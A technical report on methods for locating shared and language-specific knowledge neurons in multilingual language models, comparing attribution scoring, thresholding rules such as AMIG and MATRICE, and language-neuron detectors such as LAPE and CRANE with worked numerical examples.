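The researcher chooses the weights α₁ and α₂. If both are 1, a neuron with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 keeps its score of 0.4, while a neuron with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 has the same average but drops to 0.03. This penalty depends on the scores themselves, whereas Dai and colleagues' filter checks only whether they exceed the threshold. A single bad paraphrase can therefore lower a neuron's final score considerably. If a faulty Finnish prompt brings one of three scores down to zero, the average falls and the standard deviation rises, and both changes reduce the final score.

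### Larger models

The number of passes grows with the number of layers, and each pass takes longer in a larger model. The table shows how many passes each approach needs for one prompt, assuming 20 steps.

| Approach | BERT (12 layers, 36,864 neurons) | Llama 2 7B (32 layers, 352,256 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero each neuron separately (forward passes only) | 36,864 | 352,256 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 737,280 | 7,045,120 |
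| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 240 | 640 |
| One layer at a time, with five replaced words | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 |

*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) reports that its method took 120 seconds per question for Llama 2 7B, using 16 steps and three prompts per question on three V100 processors. That is 40 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1.5 seconds for BERT. This is practical for the 1,152 questions in the paper's two datasets, but at the same speed, 27,738 facts with nine prompts each would take nearly four months.

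Using several languages and word-by-word baselines multiplies the computation further. RML-LAMA has about 22 prompts per fact across its seven languages. If the prompt lengths in Cao and colleagues' dataset statistics are token counts, MATRICE needs about 218 baselines per fact. With 20 steps and the 32 layers of Llama 2, that is roughly 140,000 passes per fact. The largest model Cao and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, and the amount of computation is probably one reason most detailed studies of individual neurons have stayed around this size.

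### Gated layers

In Llama models, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a = u × g. Here u is a linear function of the incoming vector, and g is a gate that controls how much of u passes through. To score the neuron, a researcher has to choose whether to vary u, g or their product.

Chen, Dejl and Toni move u and hold g fixed because they found better neurons this way than by moving g. With a baseline of zero, though, the two options should give identical scores, since moving either factor from zero to its actual value while the other stays fixed takes the product from zero to a in a straight line. The difference they observed must come from something other than the formula. The program may have scaled the gate before applying its non-linear function (SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU), in which case the product would no longer follow a straight line.

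With a nonzero baseline, it matters whether we move u alone or the product ug, because replacing a word changes both u and g. If the baseline values are u′ and g′, the neuron's baseline should be u′g′, but moving u alone starts from u′g. Moving the product starts from the correct baseline, and the product is also what is usually called the neuron's activation.

### Answers with several tokens

mBERT splits "Hambourg" into two tokens, "Ham" and "bourg", so scoring a neuron for this answer requires a rule for combining them. For GPT-style models, *knowledge neurons* calculates integrated gradients once for each token of the answer and averages the results. For BERT, it accepts only single-token answers.

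Averaging across tokens can give too much weight to spelling. Once a left-to-right model has produced "Ham" in a sentence about German cities, "bourg" may follow mainly because it completes a familiar name. The neurons that produce "bourg" can make up half of the average score without contributing to the choice of city. Scoring only the first token avoids this, but it fails when the first token is as uninformative as the "To" in "Tokyo". The safest method is to score each token separately and check whether the same neurons appear.

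Chen, Dejl and Toni avoid long answers by turning each question into a multiple-choice question. The model answers with a letter, so every answer is one token long, even if the option is a full sentence. They use three prompt templates and shuffle the options so that the correct letter varies. They also give less weight to neurons that pass the threshold for many questions, multiplying each neuron's score by log(C/(n + 1)), where C is the number of questions and n is the number for which the neuron passes. With 600 questions, a neuron that passes for five gets a factor of 4.6, and one that passes for 150 gets 1.4. They drop neurons that pass for more than 30% of questions. Several of these promoted the letters "B" and "C", while others promoted the names of months or common words such as "and".

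The multiple-choice format makes languages easier to compare because the answer is "B" whether the option is "Vienna", "Vienne" or "Wien", so neurons that produce the French spelling should matter less. But choosing Vienna from a list is a different task from recalling it. Some of the neurons may compare the options or connect an option to its letter, and these could easily be common to all languages yet unrelated to the fact. The filter removes only those that appear often enough.

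### Cheaper approximations

The fastest alternative is gradient times activation. With *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, an example from the attribution toolkit Inseq, a researcher can run it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters using an ordinary graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The example also scores the correct answer against a wrong one, so a neuron that promotes all Austrian cities has little effect on the score, because it raises both "Vienna" and "Graz". But gradient times activation still misses saturated neurons.

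Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a similar approximation for comparing an original prompt with an altered one. It estimates the effect of every neuron with two forward passes and one backward pass, multiplying each neuron's gradient on the altered prompt by the difference between its two activations. In the earlier example, with zero as the altered activation, this gives 0.42 × 2 = 0.84, close to the correct 0.878. But if the curve is P(x) = sigmoid(4x − 6), which is flat near zero and rises later, the approximation gives 0.02, while the correct score is again 0.878. Taking the gradient at the other end of the path makes the method miss different neurons instead.

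Other methods change how the score is calculated. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* uses relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the model, divides it among the neurons with modified gradient rules, and scores all layers in one run. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou use a static method, which needs only the values from a single ordinary run, and report better results than with seven other methods. Static methods mostly find "value neurons", which promote the answer directly, so they add a separate step to find the "query neurons" that activate them. This distinction matters for multilingual models because a value neuron may produce the French word "Vienne" while a query neuron in an earlier layer responds to the fact in several languages.

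For a study of one fact in a few languages, combining integrated gradients with zeroing is probably the best use of limited computing time. A researcher can run integrated gradients on whole layers with five to ten steps, keep the few hundred neurons with the highest scores in any of the languages, and then zero each of them separately in every language. With 300 neurons and three languages, the zeroing takes 900 forward passes and gives the exact one-neuron score, P(a) − P(0), for each neuron in each language. Backup neurons will still look unimportant when zeroed alone, so it makes sense to keep the whole-layer scores and, where the two scores disagree, to test neurons in pairs.

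## Sorting neurons into shared and language-specific sets

Scoring gives every neuron one number per language. A researcher must then decide which neurons score high enough to count in each language, and in how many languages a neuron must count to be classed as shared. Either decision can change whether a neuron is classed as shared or language-specific.

### AMIG's thresholds and intersection

AMIG uses a separate threshold for each language. Chen and colleagues explain that attribution scores differ so much between languages that one threshold can't easily find knowledge neurons in all of them. For language k, the threshold is

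Tₖ = τₖ × (highest score of any neuron in language k)

where the researcher chooses the fraction τₖ. The set Nₖ contains every neuron that scores above Tₖ. With K languages, the language-independent knowledge neurons are the intersection of all the sets:

I = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ N_K

Suppose five neurons have these scores for the fact that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and the fraction is 0.2 in every language:

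| Neuron | English | French | Finnish | Passes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | all three |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | English |
| C | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | all three |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 | French |
| E | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | Finnish |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.016 | |

A and C are shared, and B, D and E are each specific to one language. A single threshold of 0.10 would select A, B and C in English, A and D in French, and nothing in Finnish, so the intersection would be empty.

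AMIG also lets the researcher choose a different fraction for each language. Raising only the English fraction from 0.2 to 0.25 raises the English threshold to 0.125 and removes C from the shared set. Chen and colleagues don't report the fractions they used, but anyone repeating the experiment can look for them in the official code, which GitHub user heng840 published as *AMIG*. It has a separate script for this step, get_cross_language_neurons.py.

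The overlap can be expressed as a percentage in more than one way. Jaccard similarity divides the number of neurons found in every set by the number found in at least one, which gives 2/5, or 40%, in the example. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) divides by the average set size instead, which gives 2/3, or 67%. That paper applies its formula to neurons that are strongly active at the end of a question, but the formula works equally well for knowledge neurons. Two studies may therefore report 40% and 67% for the same overlap.

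### Language-specific sets by subtraction

The simplest way to get language-specific neurons is to take a language's knowledge neurons and remove the shared ones. This is what *MEMLA* does:

Sₖ = Nₖ − I

In the example, this correctly gives B for English, D for French and E for Finnish, but only because every neuron passes in either one language or all three. Otherwise the language-specific sets can overlap, and the problem grows with the number of languages. In a study of seven languages, a neuron that passes in all of them except Korean counts as specific to six languages.

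This does little harm in *MEMLA*, which edits both kinds of neurons and uses the labels only to decide which of two trained updates to apply. But if the same sets were used to estimate how much of a model's knowledge is language-specific, the estimate would be much too high.

The stricter definition avoids this by removing every neuron that passes in any other language:

Sₖ = Nₖ − (union of the sets for all other languages)

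The neuron that fails only in Korean now belongs to neither group, which describes it better. Neurons that fit neither group may be common. For the prompt "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___", Zhao and colleagues found that mBERT's patterns of active neurons were similar in English and German, and similar in Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs. Neither "shared" nor "language-specific" fits a neuron common to English and German alone. Recording which languages each neuron passes in, and choosing labels afterwards, is more informative.

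### What happens as languages are added

Adding a language can only shrink an intersection or leave it unchanged. In their seven-language study, Cao and colleagues give this as a likely reason why manipulating AMIG's neurons had less effect than manipulating MATRICE's.

Shrinkage doesn't have to mean that the languages share less. Suppose a neuron contributes to a fact in every language, but in each language there is a 10% chance that a clumsy prompt or a borderline score makes it miss the threshold. If the misses are independent, its chance of being classed as shared depends heavily on the rule:

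| Languages tested | Passes in all | Passes in at least k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% (k = 2) |
| 7 | 48% | 97% (k = 5) |
| 12 | 28% | 97% (k = 9) |

With seven languages, strict intersection misses more than half of these neurons, and MEMLA's subtraction then labels nearly all of the missed ones language-specific. The stricter subtraction would mislabel fewer than one in 100,000. In practice, misses are not independent. A model that doesn't know a fact in Finnish will probably produce misleading scores for many neurons at once, and one such language can leave the intersection empty.

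Strict intersection also favours general-purpose neurons, which score high on almost any prompt, over neurons tied to the fact. *Darkness Visible* found eight such general-purpose neurons near the top for most of its 20 unrelated prompts. Suppose the starting set has eight neurons tied to the fact, which pass in each language 90% of the time, and two general-purpose neurons, which pass 99% of the time. After 12 languages, an average of about 2.3 of the eight and 1.8 of the two remain, so the general-purpose neurons have grown from a fifth of the set to almost half.

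For this reason, even a large overlap across many languages is hard to interpret. In *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla (2025) report knowledge neurons that overlap across up to all 10 languages they tested, and take this as a sign of a partially unified, language-independent retrieval system. They also report that some knowledge neurons encode entities, while others are more polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Either kind could be identified as a knowledge neuron in all 10 languages.

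A rule of "at least k languages" can still classify a neuron as shared when the search occasionally misses it in a language. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) relaxed their measure similarly in *Knowledge Localization* when comparing English paraphrases. To reduce the effect of search errors, they counted neurons that appeared for more than one paraphrase, rather than only those that appeared for all of them.

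Counting a neuron as shared if it passes in more than one language would be too loose, because English and French alone would be enough. The right minimum number of languages, k, depends on how similar the languages are. Four of RML-LAMA's seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so with k = 4, a neuron that only helps to spell names in Latin letters could qualify. With k = 5, it would also have to pass in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Any single k is partly arbitrary, so a study should report how many neurons pass in exactly one language, exactly two, and so on.

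### MATRICE's combined score

MATRICE avoids a separate yes-or-no decision for each language by giving each neuron one score for all of them. Cao and colleagues start from the paraphrase score described earlier (α₁ × mean − α₂ × standard deviation), written sₖ for language k. They rescale these scores to lie between 0 and 1:

s̄ₖ = (sₖ − min) / (max − min)

Next, they combine the rescaled scores across languages in the same way as the paraphrases:

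S = β₁ × mean of s̄ₖ − β₂ × standard deviation of s̄ₖ

Finally, they keep the neurons whose S is greater than τ times the highest S in the model. The second standard deviation penalises neurons that score high in some languages and low in others. The paper doesn't give values for the four weights or for τ.

As printed, the rescaling step makes it impossible to rank neurons when there are two languages. It takes the minimum and maximum over the languages for each neuron, so every neuron's lower score becomes 0 and its higher score becomes 1. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, and every neuron gets S = 0.5(β₁ − β₂). The only exception is a neuron with exactly the same score in both languages, which best fits the idea of language independence but can't be scored because the formula divides zero by zero.

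Adding more languages doesn't solve the problem. A neuron that scores 0.51 in English and 0.50 in six other languages becomes 1 in English and 0 in the rest, and so does a neuron that scores 0.50 in English and 0 in the other six. An almost perfectly shared neuron therefore gets the same S as one that matters only in English.

The paper's summary of the algorithm describes this step as normalising the score "for each language", which could instead mean taking the minimum and maximum over all neurons in one language. The table compares the two readings for neurons A to E, treating the earlier scores as sₖ, setting β₁ and β₂ to 1, and assuming that each language's minimum and maximum come from these five neurons.

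| Neuron | S, rescaled across languages (as printed) | S, rescaled within each language |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| B | −0.101 | −0.054 |
| C | 0.029 | 0.234 |
| D | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| E | −0.061 | −0.121 |

As printed, the formula ranks C above A and gives A the same score as D, which passed AMIG's threshold only in French. The second reading scores A far above the others. With τ = 0.2, it selects A and C, as AMIG does.

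The paper doesn't link to code that would show which version Cao and colleagues ran, but the second seems more likely. When they replaced the cross-language score with a plain intersection, the selected neurons had only 90.5% to 93.5% of the original effect on the model's answers, depending on the model. A ranking as arbitrary as the printed one would be unlikely to do better than an intersection.

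Under the second reading, MATRICE works much like a rule that a neuron must be strong in at least k languages. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled score of 1 in some of seven languages and 0 in the rest. With both β weights at 1, S is 0.51 if the neuron is strong in six languages, 0.26 in five and 0.08 in four. If the highest S in the model is 1 and τ is 0.2, the neuron must be strong in at least five languages to count as language-agnostic. Larger values of β₂ or τ make the rule stricter, so the number of languages required depends on the unreported weights.

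### Why beating chance is not enough

Some overlap between two sets could be a coincidence. Two random sets of 20 neurons from mBERT's 36,864 would share 20 × 20 / 36,864 = 0.011 neurons on average, so even one shared neuron would be far above the chance average.

This comparison understates the overlap expected by chance, in part because knowledge neurons are not spread evenly through the model. In mBERT, Chen and colleagues found most of them in the last few layers. If all 20 neurons in each set came from the same layer of 3,072 neurons, the expected overlap would be 0.13 neurons, 12 times as high. Drawing random sets with the same number of neurons per layer as the real sets corrects for this.

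A bigger difficulty is that neurons can recur across languages for reasons unrelated to the fact. *Language Representation Projection* (Xu, Li and Xiong, 2023) took each relation in mLAMA, such as "capital of", and selected the 20 neurons in each layer of mBERT that most often ranked near the top across the relation's prompts. The Chinese and English sets overlapped by 17.9% for the same relation and by 11.5% for different relations. Random sets of this size would overlap by less than 1%, so even the overlap between different relations was more than ten times what chance would produce.

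Xu and colleagues conclude from the gap between 17.9% and 11.5% that mBERT has language-independent knowledge neurons. The gap is good evidence that something about the relation is common to both languages, but the neurons may respond to the idea of a capital city without distinguishing Vienna from Budapest. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that neurons that respond to a relation in this general way work across languages. It used only English prompts to identify 3,000 neurons per relation in a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching off a relation's neurons lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all the languages tested, which included German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese.

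A better comparison for a single fact is therefore another fact with the same relation. The researcher compares the English neurons for Austria's capital with the French neurons for the same fact, and then with the French neurons for Hungary's capital. Suppose the first pair of sets shares six neurons out of 20 and the second shares five. Six is about 550 times the overlap expected by chance, but only one of the six is evidence of anything specific to Austria. The two facts need different answers and similarly worded prompts, and the model should answer both correctly in both languages. Averaging over many other countries makes the comparison more stable, since neighbouring countries may have more in common than most.

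Zhao and colleagues build this comparison into the selection of neurons. They select the neurons whose activations on a fact differ most from their average on other facts with the same relation, which excludes neurons that respond equally to every capital. For the top 50 neurons, the average Jaccard similarity between two languages was 0.24, or about 19 shared neurons. For English and Chinese it was 0.21, or about 17. Random sets would share 0.07 neurons on average. This is better evidence of shared facts than an overlap of attribution scores that is only greater than chance. However, the method relies on activations, and a neuron can be unusually active without affecting the answer.

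Even if two languages shared all their knowledge neurons, the sets detected for each might not match completely, because two English prompts for the same fact often lead to different neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, three attribution methods all classed the same 77% of facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as inconsistent across paraphrases. Averaged over all facts, only about 5% of the neurons found for any paraphrase were also found for another. The average was about 11% for Llama 2 and about 13% for GPT-2.

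If English prompts agree with each other this poorly, a small overlap between English and Finnish says little about Finnish. The overlap between paraphrases in one language can serve as a ceiling, with the overlap for a different fact as the floor:

sharing = (same fact, two languages − different facts, two languages) / (same fact, one language − different facts, one language)

Suppose the English and French sets share six neurons for the same fact and four for different facts, while the sets for two English paraphrases share nine and five. The ratio is (6 − 4) / (9 − 5) = 0.5, so after subtracting the overlap between different facts, English and French share half as many neurons as two English paraphrases do. Von Rad and colleagues calculated a similar ratio from switching neurons off, but this one uses only the sets. It becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, as it may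 often be in Llama 3.

### How thresholds and weak knowledge create language-specific neurons

The threshold can change the result even when the scores stay the same. The next table applies different fractions to neurons A to E.

| Fraction | Shared | Pass in at least one language | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | A, C, D | A, B, C, D, E | 60% |
| 0.2 | A, C | A, B, C, D, E | 40% |
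| 0.25 | A | A, B, C, D, E | 20% |
| 0.4 | A | A, B, D, E | 25% |
| 0.9 | A | A | 100% |

The similarity first falls and then rises as the threshold gets stricter, so a stricter threshold can make a model look either more or less language-specific. Neuron D is French-specific at a threshold of 0.2 but shared at 0.09. In this example, a study that reports a single fraction could report anything from 20% to 100%, depending on its threshold.

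A relative threshold also makes each neuron's label depend on the highest-scoring neuron in the same language. Suppose a sixth neuron, F, in another layer promotes English words in general and scores 0.80 on the English prompt. The English threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.16, so C, which scores 0.12, drops out of the English set. C is no longer shared, although its own scores have not changed. Under MEMLA's formula, C would now count as both French-specific and Finnish-specific.

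Taking a fixed number of neurons per language, such as the top 20, avoids this problem but assumes that every fact involves the same number. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, so a top-20 list may omit relevant neurons for one relation and include irrelevant ones for another. The paper also reports that the choice of internal signal affects the results.

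Poor performance in a language can have the same effect as a badly chosen threshold. As in the "Canberra" example, AMIG selects some neurons even when the model can't recall the answer. If the model can't recall Austria's capital in Finnish, the neurons AMIG selects in Finnish look Finnish-specific, and the neurons that recall the fact in English look English-specific because they aren't selected in Finnish. The method then reports two separate sets of knowledge neurons for a fact that the model can recall in only one language.

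The problem could affect most of a dataset. Zhao and colleagues measured mBERT's accuracy at 19.07% in English and 1.34% in Japanese. For the large majority of facts that mBERT gets right in English, any Japanese knowledge neurons would therefore have to come from a prompt that it gets wrong, if there is a Japanese prompt at all. Leaving out wrong answers helps, but the probability a model gives to the right answer can still differ between languages, for example 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Finnish.

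AMIG normalises its scores to add up to 1 within each layer in every language, so a low top score means that the credit is spread over more neurons, not that the layer has little effect on the answer. If 100 Finnish neurons have scores between 0.005 and 0.010, a threshold of 0.2 times the top score keeps all of them. In English, one neuron with a score of 0.50 would exclude every neuron at or below 0.10. The Finnish set would be much larger, and most of it would look Finnish-specific simply because the English set is small. Zhao and colleagues found more neuron activity for facts in low-resource languages, and more of it in the early layers. This could be a real difference in how the model represents those facts, or it could arise because the model has learned them less well.

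One way to separate the two explanations is to limit the comparison to facts to which the model gives similar probabilities in both languages. If the apparently Finnish-specific neurons mostly disappear, weak knowledge was probably the cause.

Separate thresholds for presence and absence also help. A researcher can count a neuron as present in a language above 0.2 of the top score, absent below 0.08 and undecided in between. In the example, B reaches 0.1 in French, and D reaches 0.1 in English and 0.125 in Finnish, so neither is clearly specific to one language. Only E is clearly language-specific, because it is present in Finnish and absent in the other two languages. But Finnish has the weakest scores, so E would be the first neuron to check with a second Finnish paraphrase.

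## Telling fact neurons from neurons for a language or a relation

A neuron can pass all the steps so far without being specific to the fact. On the prompt "La capitale de l'Autriche est", it may score high because it promotes French words in general, responds to "capitale de" by promoting the names of cities, or promotes "Vienne" in any text about the city. Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter can't remove such neurons, because every paraphrase of the French prompt is in French, is about a capital and has the answer "Vienne".

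Neurons that promote French words mostly end up in the French-specific set, while neurons that respond to questions about capitals can be selected in every language and end up in the shared set.

### Finding language neurons with LAPE

The most common detector of language neurons is Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. For each language k, the researcher records pₖ, the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each share by the total over all languages gives p′ₖ, and the score is the entropy of these numbers:

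LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

The entropy is low if the neuron fires mainly in one language and high if it fires equally often in all of them. With three languages, it lies between 0 and ln 3 (about 1.10).

| Neuron | English | French | Finnish | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| K | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.43 |

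For neuron G, the total is 0.90, so the normalised values are 0.056, 0.889 and 0.056, and the entropy is 0.43. K has the same entropy because its values are in the same proportions, but it hardly ever fires. To exclude neurons like K, Tang and colleagues require a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Of the rest, they keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, about 1% of those in the model. G would count as a French neuron.

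Neuron H is harder to classify. LAPE treats a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. A neuron's entropy also depends on which languages the researcher includes. Without English, H's entropy falls to 0.27 and the neuron looks specific to French. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds.

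In Llama 2 70B, LAPE selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. The second layer had around 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the numbers rose again towards the output. Chen and colleagues found most of mBERT's knowledge neurons in its last few layers, so being near the output doesn't show whether a neuron is a language neuron or a knowledge neuron.

Some of these neurons may respond to a writing system rather than a language. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the languages' shared characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, makes a more general claim about script in its title.

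### What happens when language neurons are off

Switching off the Chinese neurons in Llama 2 70B lowered the quality of its Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, as judged by GPT-4. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Switching off the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but it also lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29.

In one example, Tang and colleagues turned off the model's Simplified Chinese neurons and asked it in Simplified Chinese to describe the feelings of a climber on the summit of Mount Everest. The model wrote in Traditional characters, repeated a sentence in English and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name. The answer still made sense as a description of the climb, so turning off the neurons seems to have damaged the language more than the content.

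If switching off supposed French-specific knowledge neurons makes "Vienne" less likely as the answer to a French prompt about Austria's capital, the model may have lost the fact in French or only some of its ability to write French. Measuring the probability of "Vienna" on the same prompt helps distinguish the two. If it rises as the probability of "Vienne" falls, the model can still retrieve the capital, and the neurons probably affect the language of the answer.

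### Does firing often mean that a neuron is needed?

LAPE records when a neuron fires, but a neuron can fire in French without having much effect on French output. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) proposes counting a set of neurons as specific to a language only if the model depends on it more for that language than for others. Le and Li use relevance propagation to estimate each neuron's contribution to the output on many texts. For each language, they then calculate the kurtosis of these contributions, which is high when a neuron contributes very strongly on a few texts and little on the rest. Neurons with high kurtosis in one language are the candidates. To test whether the model depends on them, Le and Li set the candidates to zero and compare the drop in performance across languages.

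The table shows accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a different test for each language.

| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
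| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons made no difference to Vietnamese reading comprehension, while removing CRANE's reduced it to about the level of guessing among four options. This supports Le and Li's view that activity is a poor guide to importance. But the CRANE neurons are not very specific to Vietnamese, because removing them hurt English almost as much as removing the English neurons did. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese less than removing random neurons did.

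The tests also make CRANE risky as a filter for knowledge neurons. MMLU and C-Eval consist largely of exam questions that require factual knowledge, so if zeroing a set of neurons lowers the English score, the model may have lost facts rather than its ability to use English. Removing every CRANE neuron from a list of knowledge neurons could therefore remove some real knowledge neurons. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text, or using questions whose answers are in an accompanying passage, reduces this problem.

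### Using the full range of activations

LAPE's second weakness is that it reduces each activation to "above zero" or "not above zero". Suppose a neuron's activation is always around 0.5 in English and Finnish and around 3 in French. It fires on every token in all three languages, so its entropy is 1.10, the same as neuron J's, even though its activation distinguishes French from the other two.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) compares the full activation distributions instead. For each pair of languages, it measures the area the two activation curves share, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If this overlap is below a threshold, it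 assigns the neuron to the smaller group, which may contain one language or several.

The paper tested the neurons by replacing their activations with the average from other languages. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, doing this to its single-language neurons damaged performance on Wikipedia text in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as doing it to LAPE's. It also lowered accuracy on Belebele in the target language by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's neurons, and left other languages almost unchanged. Shifting random neurons by a comparable amount had only about 1% of the effect, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the damage.

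Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B but around 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer dedicated neurons for it. Part of the explanation may be that LAPE misses many of them. The distribution-aware method found that 63% to 72% of its English neurons had a negative average activation on English text. Using these neurons to switch the model from English to another language succeeded in 75% of cases on average, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons. A researcher who relies on LAPE to remove language neurons from a set of English-specific knowledge neurons could therefore leave most of them in.

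Another mismatch arises in gated models such as Llama, where LAPE measures only the gate, not the product that forms the neuron's activation. This product is positive about half the time in every language, so counting positive values does little to distinguish languages. When applied to the product, LAPE lost most of its ability to find neurons that affect only one language, while the distribution-aware method largely kept this ability. The distribution-aware method is therefore the better choice for checking knowledge neurons, whose scores usually refer to the product.

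### Neurons that several languages share

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, give neurons like H a category of their own. They count the languages in which a neuron fires more often than a threshold. A neuron is language-specific if this number is one, language-related if it is more than one but not all, and general if it is all of them. To select language neurons, they use

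score = LAPE − λ × (highest activation probability in any language)

and keep the lowest 1%. The second term favours neurons that fire often. With λ = 0.5, neuron G scores 0.03 and the nearly silent K scores 0.42, although their entropies are equal.

They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral as it answered maths problems in ten languages. Each non-English language had an average of 613 language-specific neurons and 2,006 language-related ones. Switching off both kinds harmed the model's performance in a language more than switching off the specific ones alone, so a filter that covers only single-language neurons would miss much of a model's language processing. A knowledge neuron found in French and Spanish but not in Finnish may therefore be a neuron for those two languages rather than for a fact they share. Similarly, 93% of the neurons that the distribution-aware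 method found for Chinese were shared with at least one other language, most often Japanese.

All these labels describe a neuron's average behaviour. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) classified neurons separately for each example, according to the languages in which they were active at the last token of the prompt. In BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, almost no neuron stayed in the same category for every example in a set of factual questions, though a single exception was enough to rule a neuron out. Still, a neuron that is usually active only in French may be active in all languages on the prompt about Austria, so it helps to check its activations on the prompts for the fact being studied.

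### Language neurons do more than mark the language

Language neurons may do more than control the language of the output, so it may not be safe to remove them from a list of knowledge neurons. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) give reasons to think so in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They tested whether training these neurons could help a model apply a skill learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples of XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

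| Llama 3.1 accuracy on XNLI | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tuning language neurons | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Tuning the English neurons | 80.2% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Tuning the target language's neurons | 80.1% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Tuning both | 80.1% | 74.9% | 70.0% |

Tuning the language neurons didn't help, and tuning random neurons gave similar results. But every version also trained the attention layers, and Mondal and colleagues think that this alone was enough to learn the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate what these neurons can contribute.

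Their experiments without extra training of the neurons are more informative here. In one, they fixed Llama 3.1's Chinese neurons at their average values for Chinese text and asked the model to find answers in Chinese passages. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%. The neurons must have carried something that varied with the passage or the question, because the change should have been harmless if they had only marked the text as Chinese. But the effect was inconsistent across languages, and the same change for Hindi raised the score from 38% to 40%.

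In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) amplified language-specific neurons for 18 languages. This steered the output towards nearly every language tested and sometimes improved performance in that language, but it generally worsened results in other languages. So a neuron that LAPE assigns to French may also contribute to recalling a fact. It is better to label the language neurons in a set of knowledge neurons than to remove them from the set.

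### Neurons for a relation

Dai and colleagues found that two facts in BERT shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 otherwise, which suggests that some neurons are for relations. To test this, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across a relation's facts and set their value vectors to zero. They then measured BERT's perplexity, which rises as a model gives the correct text a lower probability. Erasing the neurons for the place-of-birth relation raised perplexity by 107% on facts with that relation, but by only 1% on facts with other relations. Some of the overlap could still come from repeated answers. Many countries are in Asia, so two facts about which continent a country is in will often share a neuron that promotes the word "Asia".

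*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* looked for relation neurons directly in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. It ranked neurons by how well their activation distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about 11 others, and took the top 3,000 for each relation. (It counts the outputs of all three weight matrices in a feed-forward layer as neurons, a broader definition than this report's.) For most relations, switching these off reduced accuracy on 50 further facts about different subjects, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The neurons were therefore not tied to particular people or places.

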